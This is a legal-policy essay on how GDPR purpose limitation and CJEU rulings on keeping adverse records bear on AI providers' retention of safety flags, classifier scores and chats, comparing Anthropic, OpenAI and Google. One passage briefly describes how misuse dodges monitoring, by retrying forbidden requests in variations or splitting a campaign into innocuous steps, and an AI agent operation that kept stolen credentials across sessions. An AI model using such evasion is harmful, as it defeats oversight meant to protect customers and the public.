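| Training a detection model | Borderline | Strong safeguards in favor; identifiable chats or no deletion date against |
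| Suspending the account | Probably incompatible | Evidence that suspension would protect her |
| Advertising | Incompatible | Explicit consent that she gave freely for that use |

The provider might try to avoid the borderline result for training by classing it as research. Article 5(1)(b) treats scientific research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose if the provider has suitable safeguards. The Article 29 Working Party read the similar rule in the old directive to mean that the data must not support decisions about the people it came from, but it accepted that "statistical purposes" can be commercial. Building a classifier for a product is not obviously scientific research or statistics, so a provider that relied on this exception would be taking a risk.

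British law treats the alert differently. The ICO's *Safeguarding compatibility condition* explains that a reuse counts as compatible, without the five-factor assessment, if it is necessary to protect anyone under 18 from harm. But an alert in June is hard to call necessary if the only evidence is a remark from March. In the ICO's example, a youth club tells social services about a parent who may be abusive, so a parent is not always the right person to tell.

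### Reporting possible crimes

Under Recital 50, as reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, a company also has a legitimate interest in reporting "possible criminal acts or threats to public security" to a competent authority and passing on the relevant data. The girl's remark about suicide would not normally qualify, but if she had threatened a classmate, the provider could cite the recital to support a police referral.

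The recital covers only individual cases, or several cases about the same crime or threat, so it gives little support to a continuous supply of flagged conversations. It also concerns passing data on, and does not say that a company may keep everyone's conversations in case one proves useful. The Working Party found a plan to search household electricity readings for hidden cannabis farms incompatible with the purposes of billing and managing the network, even if the energy companies did the analysis and gave the police only the suspicious cases. Such a search would need a law that met strict conditions.

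The recital also rules out a transfer that would break a legal or professional duty of secrecy. Altman wants conversations with AI to have the same protection as those with a doctor. If legislators created a duty of secrecy for this purpose without an exception for serious threats, it could prevent OpenAI from making the referrals that the recital now supports.

### Whether safety is one purpose or several

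The CJEU held in *Digi* that compatibility needs to be assessed only if the new purpose differs from the original one. The breadth of the original purpose is therefore very important. If "safety" is a single purpose, the provider could use the March note for gentler answers, an alert, training and perhaps suspension without considering the five factors. Data minimization and storage limitation would still apply, but they would restrain the provider very little because they too depend on the purpose.

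A broad purpose can be reasonably defended. Risks overlap: a man who talks about killing himself may also talk about killing his family, and a question about a poison could relate to either. A company can't list every danger in advance, and a rule that made it ignore an unexpected one would be hard to defend. Companies also need real cases to improve their detectors. Grow Therapy's clinicians found their system's false alarms by reading conversations, and a company that could use each record only to help the person who produced it would have trouble correcting such errors.

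The Working Party gives some support to this view. It accepts an overall purpose that covers several related operations. It also considered an electricity network operator that wanted to analyze meter readings for signs of tampering by customers. It found this security monitoring compatible with providing the service, and thought that customers could expect it, provided that the operator was open about it and had a fair way to correct mistakes. Checking accounts for misuse of an AI model is quite similar.

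The argument for narrow purposes is that a broad one permits nearly anything. The provider could call each of its first four ideas for the March note "safety", yet one gives the girl a kinder answer and another takes away her account, and accepting the first does not mean accepting the second. The Working Party therefore warned companies not to name one broad purpose to justify uses that are only remotely related to it. Even a real safety benefit may not justify a second use. In another of the Working Party's examples, a local authority wanted to search housing grant claims to find overcrowded buildings without proper fire precautions. The Working Party called this borderline because tenants had supplied the data to get a grant and might face penalties as a result of the search.

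The facts of *Digi* also support defining purposes narrowly. Digi argued that its test database served the same purpose as the original data, which was to keep customer records available while it corrected the errors. The authority replied that testing was a separate purpose. The Court told the Budapest court to judge the copy by the purpose of testing and correcting errors, and the Budapest court found that purpose separate but closely linked. If repairing a customer database is a separate purpose from serving the customers, then training a detector on the record of a girl's crisis is surely a separate purpose from helping her through it.

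British law divides safety into several purposes but readily allows data to be reused for them. Annex 2 of the UK GDPR, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists automatically compatible uses, with separate entries for public security, emergencies, crime, vital interests and safeguarding. Each requires the reuse to be necessary. But the ICO's *Public security compatibility condition* suggests that public security probably includes protection against crime, disasters and "other risks to life, safety and wellbeing", which is almost as broad as "safety". Freeths' *Purpose limitation reimagined* notes that the list removes the need for a case-by-case assessment and that ministers can amend it by regulation.

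In the EU, safety is better read as several purposes than as one. A provider can still use "safety" as a heading in its privacy notice if it lists the separate purposes underneath. It would also keep most of the flexibility it needs, because the compatibility test allows closely linked uses the provider did not foresee. Von Grafenstein (2018), in *The Principle of Purpose Limitation in Data Protection Laws*, similarly treats the principle as protecting people's autonomy while leaving enough room for innovation. With narrow purposes, the provider must assess each new use and record its reasons, which takes time when a threat is new. But the assessment also makes the provider consider the effects on the user.

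### Purpose limits for trained models

The compatibility test applies to personal data, and a trained model may not contain any. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) regard this as a serious gap. They imagine a university hospital that trains a model on patients' voice recordings to predict depression and anxiety. The patients agreed to help with research. If the model is anonymous, the hospital can sell it to an insurer, which can run it on recordings of insurance applicants. The GDPR covers the insurer's use of those recordings, but applicants may have to consent to get a policy.

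A suicide-risk detector could be passed on in the same way. A provider might delete the girl's note in July, as *Digi* requires, and still have a model trained on it. An employer or insurer that obtained the model could apply it to people who had never used the assistant.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that developers train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes its training data was collected for. Anyone who trains on an existing dataset, even an anonymous one, would have to show what those purposes were. Under the proposal, a provider could use the detector to protect its users but could not sell it for screening job applicants.

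They also call the existing principle "rather toothless", partly because companies assess compatibility themselves, using vague criteria. *Digi* supports this criticism to some extent. The authority and two courts examined the company's reasoning closely, but only after a hacker had found the database. They propose requiring models with a high risk of harmful reuse to be registered with a supervisory authority, which would not have to wait for a breach.

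Much of the earlier literature on big data considered purpose limitation incompatible with research that looks for unexpected patterns. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that limits on models would help such research, because people share data more willingly if they trust that it will be used only for the agreed purpose. In *Purpose limitation and machine learning*, Funta and Kohlenz discuss sales, where companies hold purchase histories and loyalty-card data, and find the difficulties particularly pronounced there.

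The proposal does not settle how broad a purpose may be. Its example of a purpose for a model is "medical care", which could cover both a hospital's diagnostic tool and an app that monitors patients at home. A provider that could register a detector for "safety" could probably sell it to schools, prisons and employers without changing the stated purpose.

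## EU court rulings on how long adverse records may be kept

A record that someone seemed dangerous has no natural end date, unlike the test database in *Digi*, which Digi stopped needing when the tests were over. The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with similar records in three cases, about former debtors, air passengers and people with criminal convictions, whose data a company or the police wanted to keep in case it mattered later. A fourth case concerned Facebook's use of personal data for advertising without any time limit. The Court did not set a general maximum period in any of these cases, but its reasoning can help an AI provider decide how long to keep a flag or a note.

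### Discharged debts and the SCHUFA credit agency

German courts released two insolvent people, whom the Court calls UF and AB, from their remaining debts in December 2020 and March 2021. Germany publishes these decisions online, where creditors can find them, and removes them after six months. The credit agency SCHUFA copied them into its own database and kept them for three years. When UF and AB asked it to delete the entries, it refused, and the data-protection authority of the state of Hesse found SCHUFA's practice lawful.

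SCHUFA relied on legitimate interests, the legal basis that most routine safety monitoring would probably need. In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), which is separate from its ruling on SCHUFA's credit scores, the CJEU accepted that lenders have a legitimate interest in knowing whether a customer can repay, which EU law obliges them to check. But storing the records was lawful only if it was necessary and the former debtors' rights did not outweigh the lenders' interest. For the storage period, the Court treated these two conditions as one question, because deciding whether a shorter period would be enough involves weighing the two sides' interests.

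Lenders treat a discharge as a mark against an applicant, which can make it hard for that person to meet basic needs, and the harm grows the longer the agency keeps the record. The discharge is also supposed to let people return to economic life, which is difficult if lenders can still see it. The German legislature had already decided that the debtor's interests came first after six months, when the record is cleared from the public register. The Court therefore held that SCHUFA could not rely on legitimate interests to keep the data any longer and had to delete it as soon as possible.

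The Court left it to the German court to decide whether SCHUFA's second copy was strictly necessary even during the first six months, while the public register was still available. SCHUFA had no specific reason to store any particular entry and did so in case a lender asked. It argued that it could not answer in time if it collected the data only after each request. Companies also keep safety flags in case they are needed later, but they have no public register to consult instead.

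SCHUFA took its three-year period from a code of conduct that the credit agencies' association had written and the regulator had approved. According to the CJEU, such a code cannot change the conditions in Article 6 of the GDPR. If AI companies agreed on a standard period for keeping safety flags, a regulator's approval would not protect them if a court found it too long. A regulator's rejection of a user's complaint would not be final either, because the same judgment requires national courts to be able to review such decisions in full.

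Most safety records have no fixed time limit like the German six-month rule. The EU's temporary law on scanning for child sexual abuse material is one of the few to have set a period, and no comparable law sets how long a remark about suicide or violence stays relevant. A provider that sets its own period has an incentive to choose a long one, because people would blame it for deleting a warning too early but would rarely notice if it kept one too long.

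### Air passengers with and without a link to a risk

Airlines must send EU governments passenger name records, which include itineraries, contact details, and payment and baggage information. A special unit in each country compares the records with police databases and with set criteria to look for terrorists and serious criminals. Belgium kept every passenger's record for five years. The unit masked the identifying details after six months, but the authorities could get them unmasked. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the law.

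The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) allowed the authorities to keep everyone's records for the first six months. One aim of the system is to find people whom the police don't already suspect, so nobody can know in advance whose record will matter. An AI provider could make the same argument for keeping records of questions that look ordinary until they form a pattern.

After six months, the authorities can keep a passenger's data only if they have "objective material" suggesting that the passenger may present a risk of terrorism or serious crime. The Court found that if the checks have found nothing, there is not even an indirect connection between that passenger's data and the purpose of keeping it. Where there is a connection, the authorities can keep the data for up to five years. The Court was also concerned about the scale of the Belgian approach, because anyone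 who flew more than once every five years could have stayed in the database indefinitely.

The Court's example of objective material is a "verified positive match", meaning an automated result that a person has confirmed. This condition excludes most results, because in 2018 and 2019 human reviewers found that the automated system was wrong about at least five out of every six passengers it identified. A safety flag that nobody has reviewed is similar to an unverified match, so on this reasoning it would not justify keeping a user's data after the initial period.

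The CJEU also ruled out putting the records into a single database that officials could consult for other purposes, because officials might then use the records for those purposes. This ruling is relevant to an AI provider that stores safety notes alongside data for personalization or marketing.

Privacy campaigners had hoped for stricter limits. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* reflects their objection that governments can still keep data for six months on people who are not suspected of anything.

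### Police records kept until death

A Bulgarian court convicted a man, identified in the judgment as NG, of failing to tell the truth as a witness and gave him a one-year suspended sentence. In March 2020, after he had stayed out of trouble for the required time, he obtained legal rehabilitation, which erased the conviction. He then asked the police to delete their own record of him, but they refused because Bulgarian law did not include rehabilitation among the grounds for deletion. If someone had a final conviction for an intentional offence prosecuted by the state, the police kept the record, including fingerprints, a photograph and a DNA sample, until the person died.

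The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024) in this case, C-118/22, accepted that the police may still need such data after the conviction has been erased, because it could connect the person to another crime or clear them of one. The Court objected to applying a single period to everyone in the Bulgarian category, which covered many offences and people who posed different risks of reoffending. A lifelong record might be justified for some serious crimes, but the law had to take account of factors such as the seriousness of the offence and whether the person had reoffended. NG's rehabilitation did not by itself determine how long his record could be kept, because a police record has a different purpose from a criminal record. But since rehabilitation depended on his committing no further intentional offence for a certain time, it could indicate that he now posed less of a risk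 and so shorten the period.

The Court required the police to review periodically whether they still needed the data, and it gave people a right to have their data erased once the police no longer needed it. It did not require a fixed date for automatic deletion.

A later case went further in the police's favor. MediaLaws' *Case C-57/23 (Policejní presidium)* describes a Czech deputy minister who had used his influence to secure a subsidy for an association he knew did not qualify. The police took his biometric and genetic data during the criminal proceedings. In November 2025 the Court held that the police may keep such data even about people who are only suspected or charged, according to Agence Europe. heise online's *ECJ* reports that national law need not set a maximum period if it sets time limits for regularly reviewing whether storage is still necessary and the police check that any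 extension is absolutely necessary.

### Facebook's use of data for advertising

In 2018, Facebook users in the EU had to accept new terms of service to keep using the site. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, accepted them. He said that he then regularly received advertisements and event invitations aimed at gay men, according to SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* (2024). Austria's Supreme Court asked whether Facebook's owner, Meta, could combine and analyze all the data it held about a user, from Facebook and elsewhere, for targeted advertising "without restriction as to time or type of data", as quoted in noyb's *CJEU*.

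The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024) held that a company may not use personal data for targeted advertising without any time limit. The Court had no specific period to examine, like SCHUFA's three years, and it did not set one. The judgment has less to do with adverse records than the other three, but it does rule out the common approach of keeping everything and deciding later what is useful. An AI provider would come close to this if it calculated a user's risk score from every message the user had ever sent. Preventing a death is a much better reason than selling advertisements and could justify using more data, but it would still be hard to explain why a recipe request from four years ago was necessary.

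Schrems had also mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court held that this did not allow Meta to process other data about his orientation from outside Facebook to show him personalized advertisements. Meta says it does not use sensitive data for this purpose, according to the BBC's *Meta must limit data for personalised ads*. By the same logic, a user who has written publicly about a past suicide attempt has not given an AI provider permission to compile a file on their mental health.

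### Tests for a retention period

The clearest test in these judgments is whether the person is still linked to the risk. For air passengers, the link must be objective and individual after six months. For people with convictions, it can weaken over the years until it no longer justifies the record. An AI provider that keeps a record should therefore be able to point to something the user said or did. It would not be enough that the user belongs to an age group in which violence is more common, or that almost anyone could turn out to be dangerous.

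How long a record is kept must also match its purpose, which requires some idea of how quickly the risk fades. A threat to attack a concert loses much of its relevance after the concert, although it may still be informative about the person who made it. Repeated attempts over several months to get help with a pathogen probably stay relevant for much longer. Setting one period for all safety records would repeat Bulgaria's mistake. OpenAI sought advice from clinicians for its safety summaries, and that is the right kind of evidence for setting these periods.

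Someone must periodically check whether the record is still needed. This requirement comes mainly from the police cases, but under Recital 39 of the GDPR, companies should also set time limits for deletion or periodic review. A provider with a million flags could hardly have staff review each one, so it would do better to let flags expire automatically and require a reason for any extension. In *SCHUFA*, the person could also prompt a review by objecting under Article 21, but users can't object to a flag they don't know about. In the Bulgarian case, the CJEU said people must normally be told the storage period, or how the police set it, so that they can judge whether it is appropriate and ask for deletion. The GDPR contains the same duty to inform people.

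Finally, people not confirmed as a risk should get more protection than people with a confirmed link. The passenger ruling strongly supports this. In C-118/22, the Court also cited *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the blanket retention of fingerprints and DNA from people suspected but not convicted. The other rulings give weaker support. Nobody disputed that UF and AB had been insolvent, the Facebook case did not raise the issue, and the Czech ruling lets the police keep some data about mere suspects.

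### How far the rulings bind assistant providers

*SCHUFA* and the Facebook case apply directly to AI providers. Both interpret the GDPR in disputes involving private companies, and national courts and regulators must follow the Court's interpretation. An AI provider could argue that its facts differ, for instance because safety flags protect lives and credit records protect money, but it would have to do so within the Court's framework.

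The passenger and police rulings concern state surveillance under two separate directives, and there are good reasons not to apply them to a company. A government can arrest people based on its records, while a provider acting alone can usually do no worse than close an account. Passengers can't opt out of a system that applies to every airline, but users can choose another assistant or none. The police must also meet a strict necessity standard for biometric and genetic data, and chat transcripts are neither.

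The six-month limit for passengers doesn't transfer either, because it comes from the passenger directive. SCHUFA's limit was also six months, but it came from a German rule about insolvency notices. These were unrelated choices by two legislatures, so they don't establish that EU law lets companies keep adverse records for six months.

There is a stronger case for applying the Court's reasoning about police records to private companies. The police directive limits storage in almost the same words as the GDPR, and in C-118/22 the Court treated data minimization as an expression of proportionality, a general principle of EU law. In *SCHUFA*, the Court also required a private company's storage to be strictly necessary, and it relied on the same rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter. Hoofnagle and colleagues describe applying these principles to private companies as a basic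 difference from American law. The United States first applied fair information principles seriously to the government and to credit reporting, while Europe also applied them to dealings between businesses and citizens.

The passenger ruling also means that an AI provider screening for violence cannot rely on the GDPR's exemption for work by competent authorities to prevent or detect crime. The CJEU held that airlines remain under the GDPR when they collect and transfer passenger data for that purpose, because they do not exercise public authority, and AI companies do not exercise it either.

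The arguments about state power are also less convincing for some safety records than for others. A flag for suicide risk is health data, which the GDPR protects as strictly as genetic data. A police referral can turn a private record into a state one. Conversations with an assistant can reveal far more about a person than a flight booking.

On balance, the limits in these rulings carry over to companies better than the permissions do. If the police can't keep a harmless passenger's data for five years to fight terrorism, a company will struggle to justify doing something similar on its own initiative. But the police being allowed to keep everyone's flight data for six months doesn't by itself justify a company keeping everyone's conversations for that long. Unlike a company that writes its own rules, the authorities were bound by a statute that listed the permitted purposes and required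 independent approval before anyone could see the full data after six months.

### Three users

Suppose a provider has three users. Anna has never triggered a flag. A classifier flagged Ben for planning violence, but he was writing a thriller. Carl described a plan to attack a former employer, and a reviewer who read the conversation concluded that he meant it.

The provider may have good reasons to store Anna's conversations, such as letting her return to them, but those reasons don't by themselves justify continuing to search them for danger. A short window for detecting patterns across conversations seems defensible if the provider can show that it needs one. After that, nothing links her to a risk, and the provider should not keep a separate safety copy.

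Ben's position depends on whether anybody notices the mistake. If a reviewer does, the provider should remove the flag promptly. It might keep the transcript a little longer if Ben wants to complain about a suspension, but only for that purpose. C-118/22 mentions a similar option for the police, who must restrict the use of data instead of erasing it if they need it as evidence. If nobody reviews the flag, the provider can't tell Ben from Carl, which is the best argument for keeping unreviewed flags only briefly. Keeping a flag longer would require someone to read the conversation. That is itself an intrusion, but keeping an unchecked accusation for years seems worse.

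The provider can keep Carl's record for longer, but not automatically forever, because NG won even with a criminal conviction and the provider's reviewer is not a court. The period should reflect how serious and specific the plan was, and a long time without further signs of danger should count in Carl's favor. The provider can also keep less as time passes. It needs his contact details and the reason for the ban to stop him from opening a new account, but perhaps not every word he wrote.

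| Test | Anna, never flagged | Ben, flagged by mistake | Carl, confirmed as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a risk | None | Only apparent, and gone once a reviewer finds the mistake | Individual and checked by a person |
| Period | A short detection window at most | Until the mistake is found, or a short expiry date if nobody checks | Longer, depending on the seriousness of the plan |
| Review | Automatic deletion, with no extension | Prompt human review, and a way for Ben to contest the flag | At set intervals, with a reason for each extension |
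| Protection for people not confirmed as a risk | Full | Full, including while the flag is unreviewed | Does not apply, but he can still object and ask for deletion |

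## Anthropic's retention periods of 30 days, two years and seven years

Anthropic publishes specific retention periods for its safety records, while OpenAI has published none for its safety summaries. Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for two years and the classifier's scores for seven. In June 2026 it also began requiring 30 days of data storage for business customers whose contracts had previously ruled out any storage, and some of them objected.

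### The current schedule

When someone with a personal account deletes a chat, it disappears from their history at once and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* If the company's automated systems flag a chat as a violation of its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude, Anthropic can keep the conversation for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven.

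Business customers' flagged chats have the same limits. Some of these customers build Claude into their own software through its API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic normally deletes their prompts and answers automatically within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

Neither page requires a person to confirm a violation before the longer periods apply. Anthropic could therefore keep Ben's chat for up to two years and his score for up to seven, even though a classifier mistook his thriller for a plan. It could keep the chat beyond two years, because it reserves the right to keep chats "as necessary to combat violations".

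### Changes from an older policy

Anthropic used to keep safety scores for seven years "for all products", according to its *Data input controls and audit*, an undated page that sets out older terms. That period was not limited to flagged chats, so Anthropic could apparently have kept scores for seven years on someone who had only ever asked for recipes. The present wording covers only flagged chats, which is an improvement. However, a classifier has to assess a chat before flagging it, and Anthropic's current retention pages give no period for the scores of chats that are not flagged.

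Anthropic used to keep business customers' prompts for 90 days if they might break its rules. It now keeps flagged prompts for up to two years, which was already the limit for flagged consumer chats. It has shortened the period for feedback, such as a thumbs-down rating and the attached conversation, from ten years to five.

### Training on flagged chats after an opt-out

Consumers can turn off a setting that lets Anthropic train models on their chats. Under the consumer terms Anthropic adopted in 2025, it may still train on material flagged for safety review after a user opts out. Anthropic tells users who opt out that it will not use their previous or new chats for future training, and its retention page does not mention the exception for flagged chats.

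An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* already allowed the company to train models for its safety team on flagged conversations without the user's agreement. Anthropic would first separate the text from the user's ID, but it could reconnect the two to enforce its rules, so the text was still personal data under the GDPR. This also weakens the functional separation that the Article 29 Working Party recommended, because the same material could be used both to train a model and to act against the person who wrote it. The policy also mentioned training "internal generative models", which goes beyond classifiers.

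Anthropic has good reason not to let the opt-out cover everything, because people who intend to misuse Claude could switch the setting off, and the classifiers would then learn mostly from people with no such intent. Wrongly flagged chats are also useful because they can teach a classifier what not to flag. Neither reason requires Anthropic to keep the chats traceable to users, and Anthropic could state the exception next to the setting.

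### The 30-day rule of June 2026

Under zero data retention, a provider does not store a business customer's prompts and responses after answering. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Business users of these models had to accept 30 days of storage, even if they bought access through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. They could still use older models without storage. Nothing changed for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already kept.

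Anthropic's reason was that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Someone might send hundreds of variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work, or split an espionage or extortion campaign into steps that look ordinary on their own.

The rule came with safeguards. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records every access. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged the data or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

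Anthropic's description of these safeguards has changed. In the June version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, reviewers' tools prevented them from copying or exporting conversations, and Anthropic could keep data beyond 30 days only for a safety investigation or a legal duty. The later version omits the restriction on copying and replaces the investigation with an automated flag as a reason to keep data longer. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models up to November, refers to a safety investigation again but calls 30 days a minimum. These may be only differences in wording, but an investigation suggests that somebody has a reason to keep a particular conversation, while an automated flag may be one of thousands of mistakes.

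Anthropic also promised at launch not to use the data to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety. In a forum thread by lebovic, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a commenter quoted this promise but was unimpressed, because Anthropic had promised deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases". The commenter added that when an AI agent does the programming, its traffic can include a company's entire codebase. The promise also does not specify what counts as safety, and it does not clearly exclude training classifiers.

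Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 within a day or so of the launch while its lawyers studied the new terms. Microsoft was worried about customer data and confidential information. Okemwa, in *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, adds that a rival company could gain access to flagged material during an investigation, and that Anthropic could keep the material for up to two years.

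According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, other customers, such as law firms, banks and drug companies, often work under legal rules about who may see privileged documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. They wanted their own trained staff to review any flags. If a new company had held their data, they would also have had to notify their own customers and change contracts.

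Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic acknowledged that the rule posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. OpenAI did not follow, and in August it announced that it was testing a way to find patterns of misuse while preserving zero data retention.

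On September 1, twelve weeks after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced its own system for monitoring records that customers hold. It gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready, and later extended this to Fable 5.2. Anthropic says the arrangement is temporary and covers customers' internal applications. Business customers without it remain under the 30-day rule.

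### Evidence that detection needs history

There is fairly good evidence that some attacks span several sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, writes that a September report from Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic also reports cases in which someone stole a business customer's login details. Such theft is hard to detect without records of earlier traffic, because abnormal activity has to be compared with what the customer normally does.

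OpenAI agrees about the problem but chose a different solution. According to Axios, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, told reporters that a user might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. The claim that companies need some history is more credible because two competitors with opposite commercial positions on storage both make it.

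None of this shows how much history they need. An attack that lasts three days supports a period of three days. To justify 30, Anthropic would have to show how far apart the connected requests usually are and how many cases a shorter window would miss. As a made-up example, suppose it found 100 such attacks in a year and could have detected 95 of them with ten days of data. The other 20 days would help catch five attacks and triple the amount of innocent customers' data stored at any time. That might still be worthwhile if the five were the most dangerous, but customers could at least see the tradeoff.

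### The legitimate-interests test

Anthropic's archived privacy policy listed detecting and preventing misuse among its legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Article 29 Working Party in 2018, adopted its final guidance on this legal basis on November 10. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), a company has to meet three conditions, and must assess and document them before it starts:

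- It must pursue an interest that is lawful, clearly stated, and "present and effective".
- It must need the data, which means that no less restrictive method would reasonably work just as well.
- The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest, considering the effects on them, what they could reasonably expect and any extra safeguards.

The EDPB's 2024 draft illustrated the first condition with a neighbourhood-watch group that wanted to install cameras "for the greater good of society". This was too vague, because the group named no particular safety problem. The draft also described a newspaper that kept former subscribers' details in case it ever launched another magazine, which was too speculative. Preventing break-ins of a kind that Anthropic has already documented is specific and current enough to meet the condition. The archived policy also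 listed "other trust and safety protocols" among the interests, and that phrase is closer to the neighbourhood-watch group's vague aim.

In a report on a consultation about online platforms, the EDPB (2026) recorded support for its view that legitimate interests can cover a platform's voluntary investigations into illegal content. But a chat can break Anthropic's Usage Policy without being illegal.

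Most companies in an EDPB collection of cases failed at the balancing stage, according to PPC Land. The final guidelines may make that stage somewhat easier. The lawyer Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, reads them as more flexible than the draft. On Wery's reading, companies can count the benefits of the processing and safeguards that the GDPR already requires, and regulators should be slow to replace a company's reasonable assessment with their own. Anthropic's access log and automatic deletion would then count in its favor.

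For business customers, the first question is whether Anthropic is the controller. Anthropic decided on both the storage and its purpose, and customers can't use the model without turning storage on. It is therefore difficult for Anthropic to say that it keeps the data for 30 days only on the customer's behalf, even though the customer formally turns on storage in its settings, which looks like an instruction to a processor.

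### Whether 30 days is necessary

The 30-day period for deleted consumer chats is close to the one month the GDPR normally gives a company to answer a deletion request, and Anthropic may need that time to clear its systems. The business rule is harder to assess because it makes Anthropic store everything, including the work of customers who have done nothing suspicious.

Anthropic could store less revealing records, such as scores and the times of requests, and delete the text. But a score for each request would lose the details that connect requests, which the system needs to find. Keeping the full text also lets Anthropic search the previous weeks again when it learns of a new kind of attack. Anthropic could still reduce what it keeps in stages, for example by deleting conversations after ten days and keeping only scores for the remaining 20.

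OpenAI's developer documentation describes a narrower option called Safety Retention. Under it, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and it then stores only what its classifiers flag. This intrudes on far fewer people. But it would miss an attack made up of harmless-looking requests, because the classifiers would not flag them, so Anthropic can fairly argue that it is less effective.

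Customer-controlled storage is a more serious challenge to the 30-day rule. If automated monitoring works just as well on records that Anthropic's staff cannot open, Anthropic will struggle to show that it needs its own copy for customers who could use that system. The temporary return of zero data retention does not prove that the rule was unnecessary, because Anthropic chose which customers received it and still checks their requests as they arrive. For now, keeping records for 30 days with restricted access seems defensible for customers without an equally effective alternative, provided Anthropic can show why a shorter period would fail.

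### Whether two years is necessary

Anthropic has more reason to keep a flagged conversation than an ordinary one, because the flagged one is linked to a possible risk. It may need the text to investigate an account, answer an appeal or recognize a later attempt at misuse. A wrongly flagged user may also need the text to appeal.

Anthropic once had a 90-day period for business customers, which makes the two-year period harder to justify, and it doesn't explain on its retention pages what has changed. Its models have become far more capable since then, which might justify a longer period for the gravest cases but doesn't obviously justify the same maximum for a minor breach of the rules as for a serious attempt to make a weapon. The EU's Court of Justice objected to a similar lack of distinction in Bulgaria's police records.

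A shorter period would probably be enough for most flags. Anthropic doesn't need to keep a mistakenly flagged chat like Ben's after his appeal ends. If nobody has reviewed a flag after, say, 90 days, the investigation that Anthropic kept the text for has apparently not happened, and Anthropic should delete the text. For confirmed violations, it could often keep the relevant passages and delete the rest, although a passage without its context can mislead a later reader. Two years is easier to defend for the few cases that are both confirmed and serious.

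### Whether seven years is necessary

The strongest argument for keeping scores this long is that they help identify repeat offenders. Someone whom Anthropic has banned may return after several years, and a series of borderline scores can reveal a persistence that no single conversation shows. If Anthropic deleted the scores sooner, people could more easily avoid detection by waiting. A score also reveals much less than a transcript, so keeping the score after deleting the text is, in one sense, a form of data minimization.

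Appeals and lawsuits are another possible reason. People in England generally have six years to sue over a broken contract, and companies often keep business records for about seven years to allow for such claims. Auditors could also use old scores to check whether a classifier flags people who write in imperfect English more often than others, or whether an update doubled the number of flags. Anthropic has not said whether it chose seven years for any of these reasons.

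A score alone is poorly suited to all of these uses. Unlike Carl's contact details, it can't help Anthropic recognize a banned user who opens a new account. Anthropic may have deleted the conversation after two years, so in a later appeal the score would show that a classifier had flagged something, but nobody could check whether the classifier was right. Auditors don't need names to measure flagging rates, but they do need a sample of the conversations to check for errors.

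For up to five years, then, the score can remain as a mark against a user without the transcript it was based on. If a classifier wrongly flagged a 19-year-old student over a chemistry assignment, her score could stay on file until she was 26, by which time the transcript that could prove the mistake would have been deleted. The score's meaning also depends on the classifier that produced it. If Anthropic replaces the classifier in 2027, a 0.9 from the old one may not mean the same as a 0.9 given in 2033.

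Seven years therefore seems too long to keep a score that nobody has reviewed. For a confirmed serious violation, Anthropic could keep a short entry with the date, what the person did and the reviewer's reason, and check periodically whether it still needs the entry. The entry would reveal more than a score, so it is worse on a strict reading of minimization, but it would be fairer because the person could understand and dispute it. If the flag concerns someone's health, Anthropic would also need an exception under Article 9, however long it kept the record.

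### Periods at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI says it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days, and that these can include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. The figures below for Google come from Google's published terms and help pages as of 2025.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations | Classifier results |
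|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, personal accounts | Within 30 days of the user deleting them | Up to 2 years if flagged | Up to 7 years if the chat is flagged |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged | Up to 7 years if the chat is flagged |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | No separate period, but longer storage is possible | Up to 30 days, with the same exceptions |
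| Google Gemini app (2025) | 18 months by default, which users can change | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has seen them, separated from the account | No period given |
| Google Gemini API (2025) | 55 days for abuse monitoring | No separate period | No period given |

The table does not show which company is strictest in practice. Google's three-year period applies to any chat a reviewer has seen, including one chosen for quality checks. OpenAI's exception for preventing harm has no stated maximum, so OpenAI could keep a file on an account it considers dangerous for much longer than 30 days.

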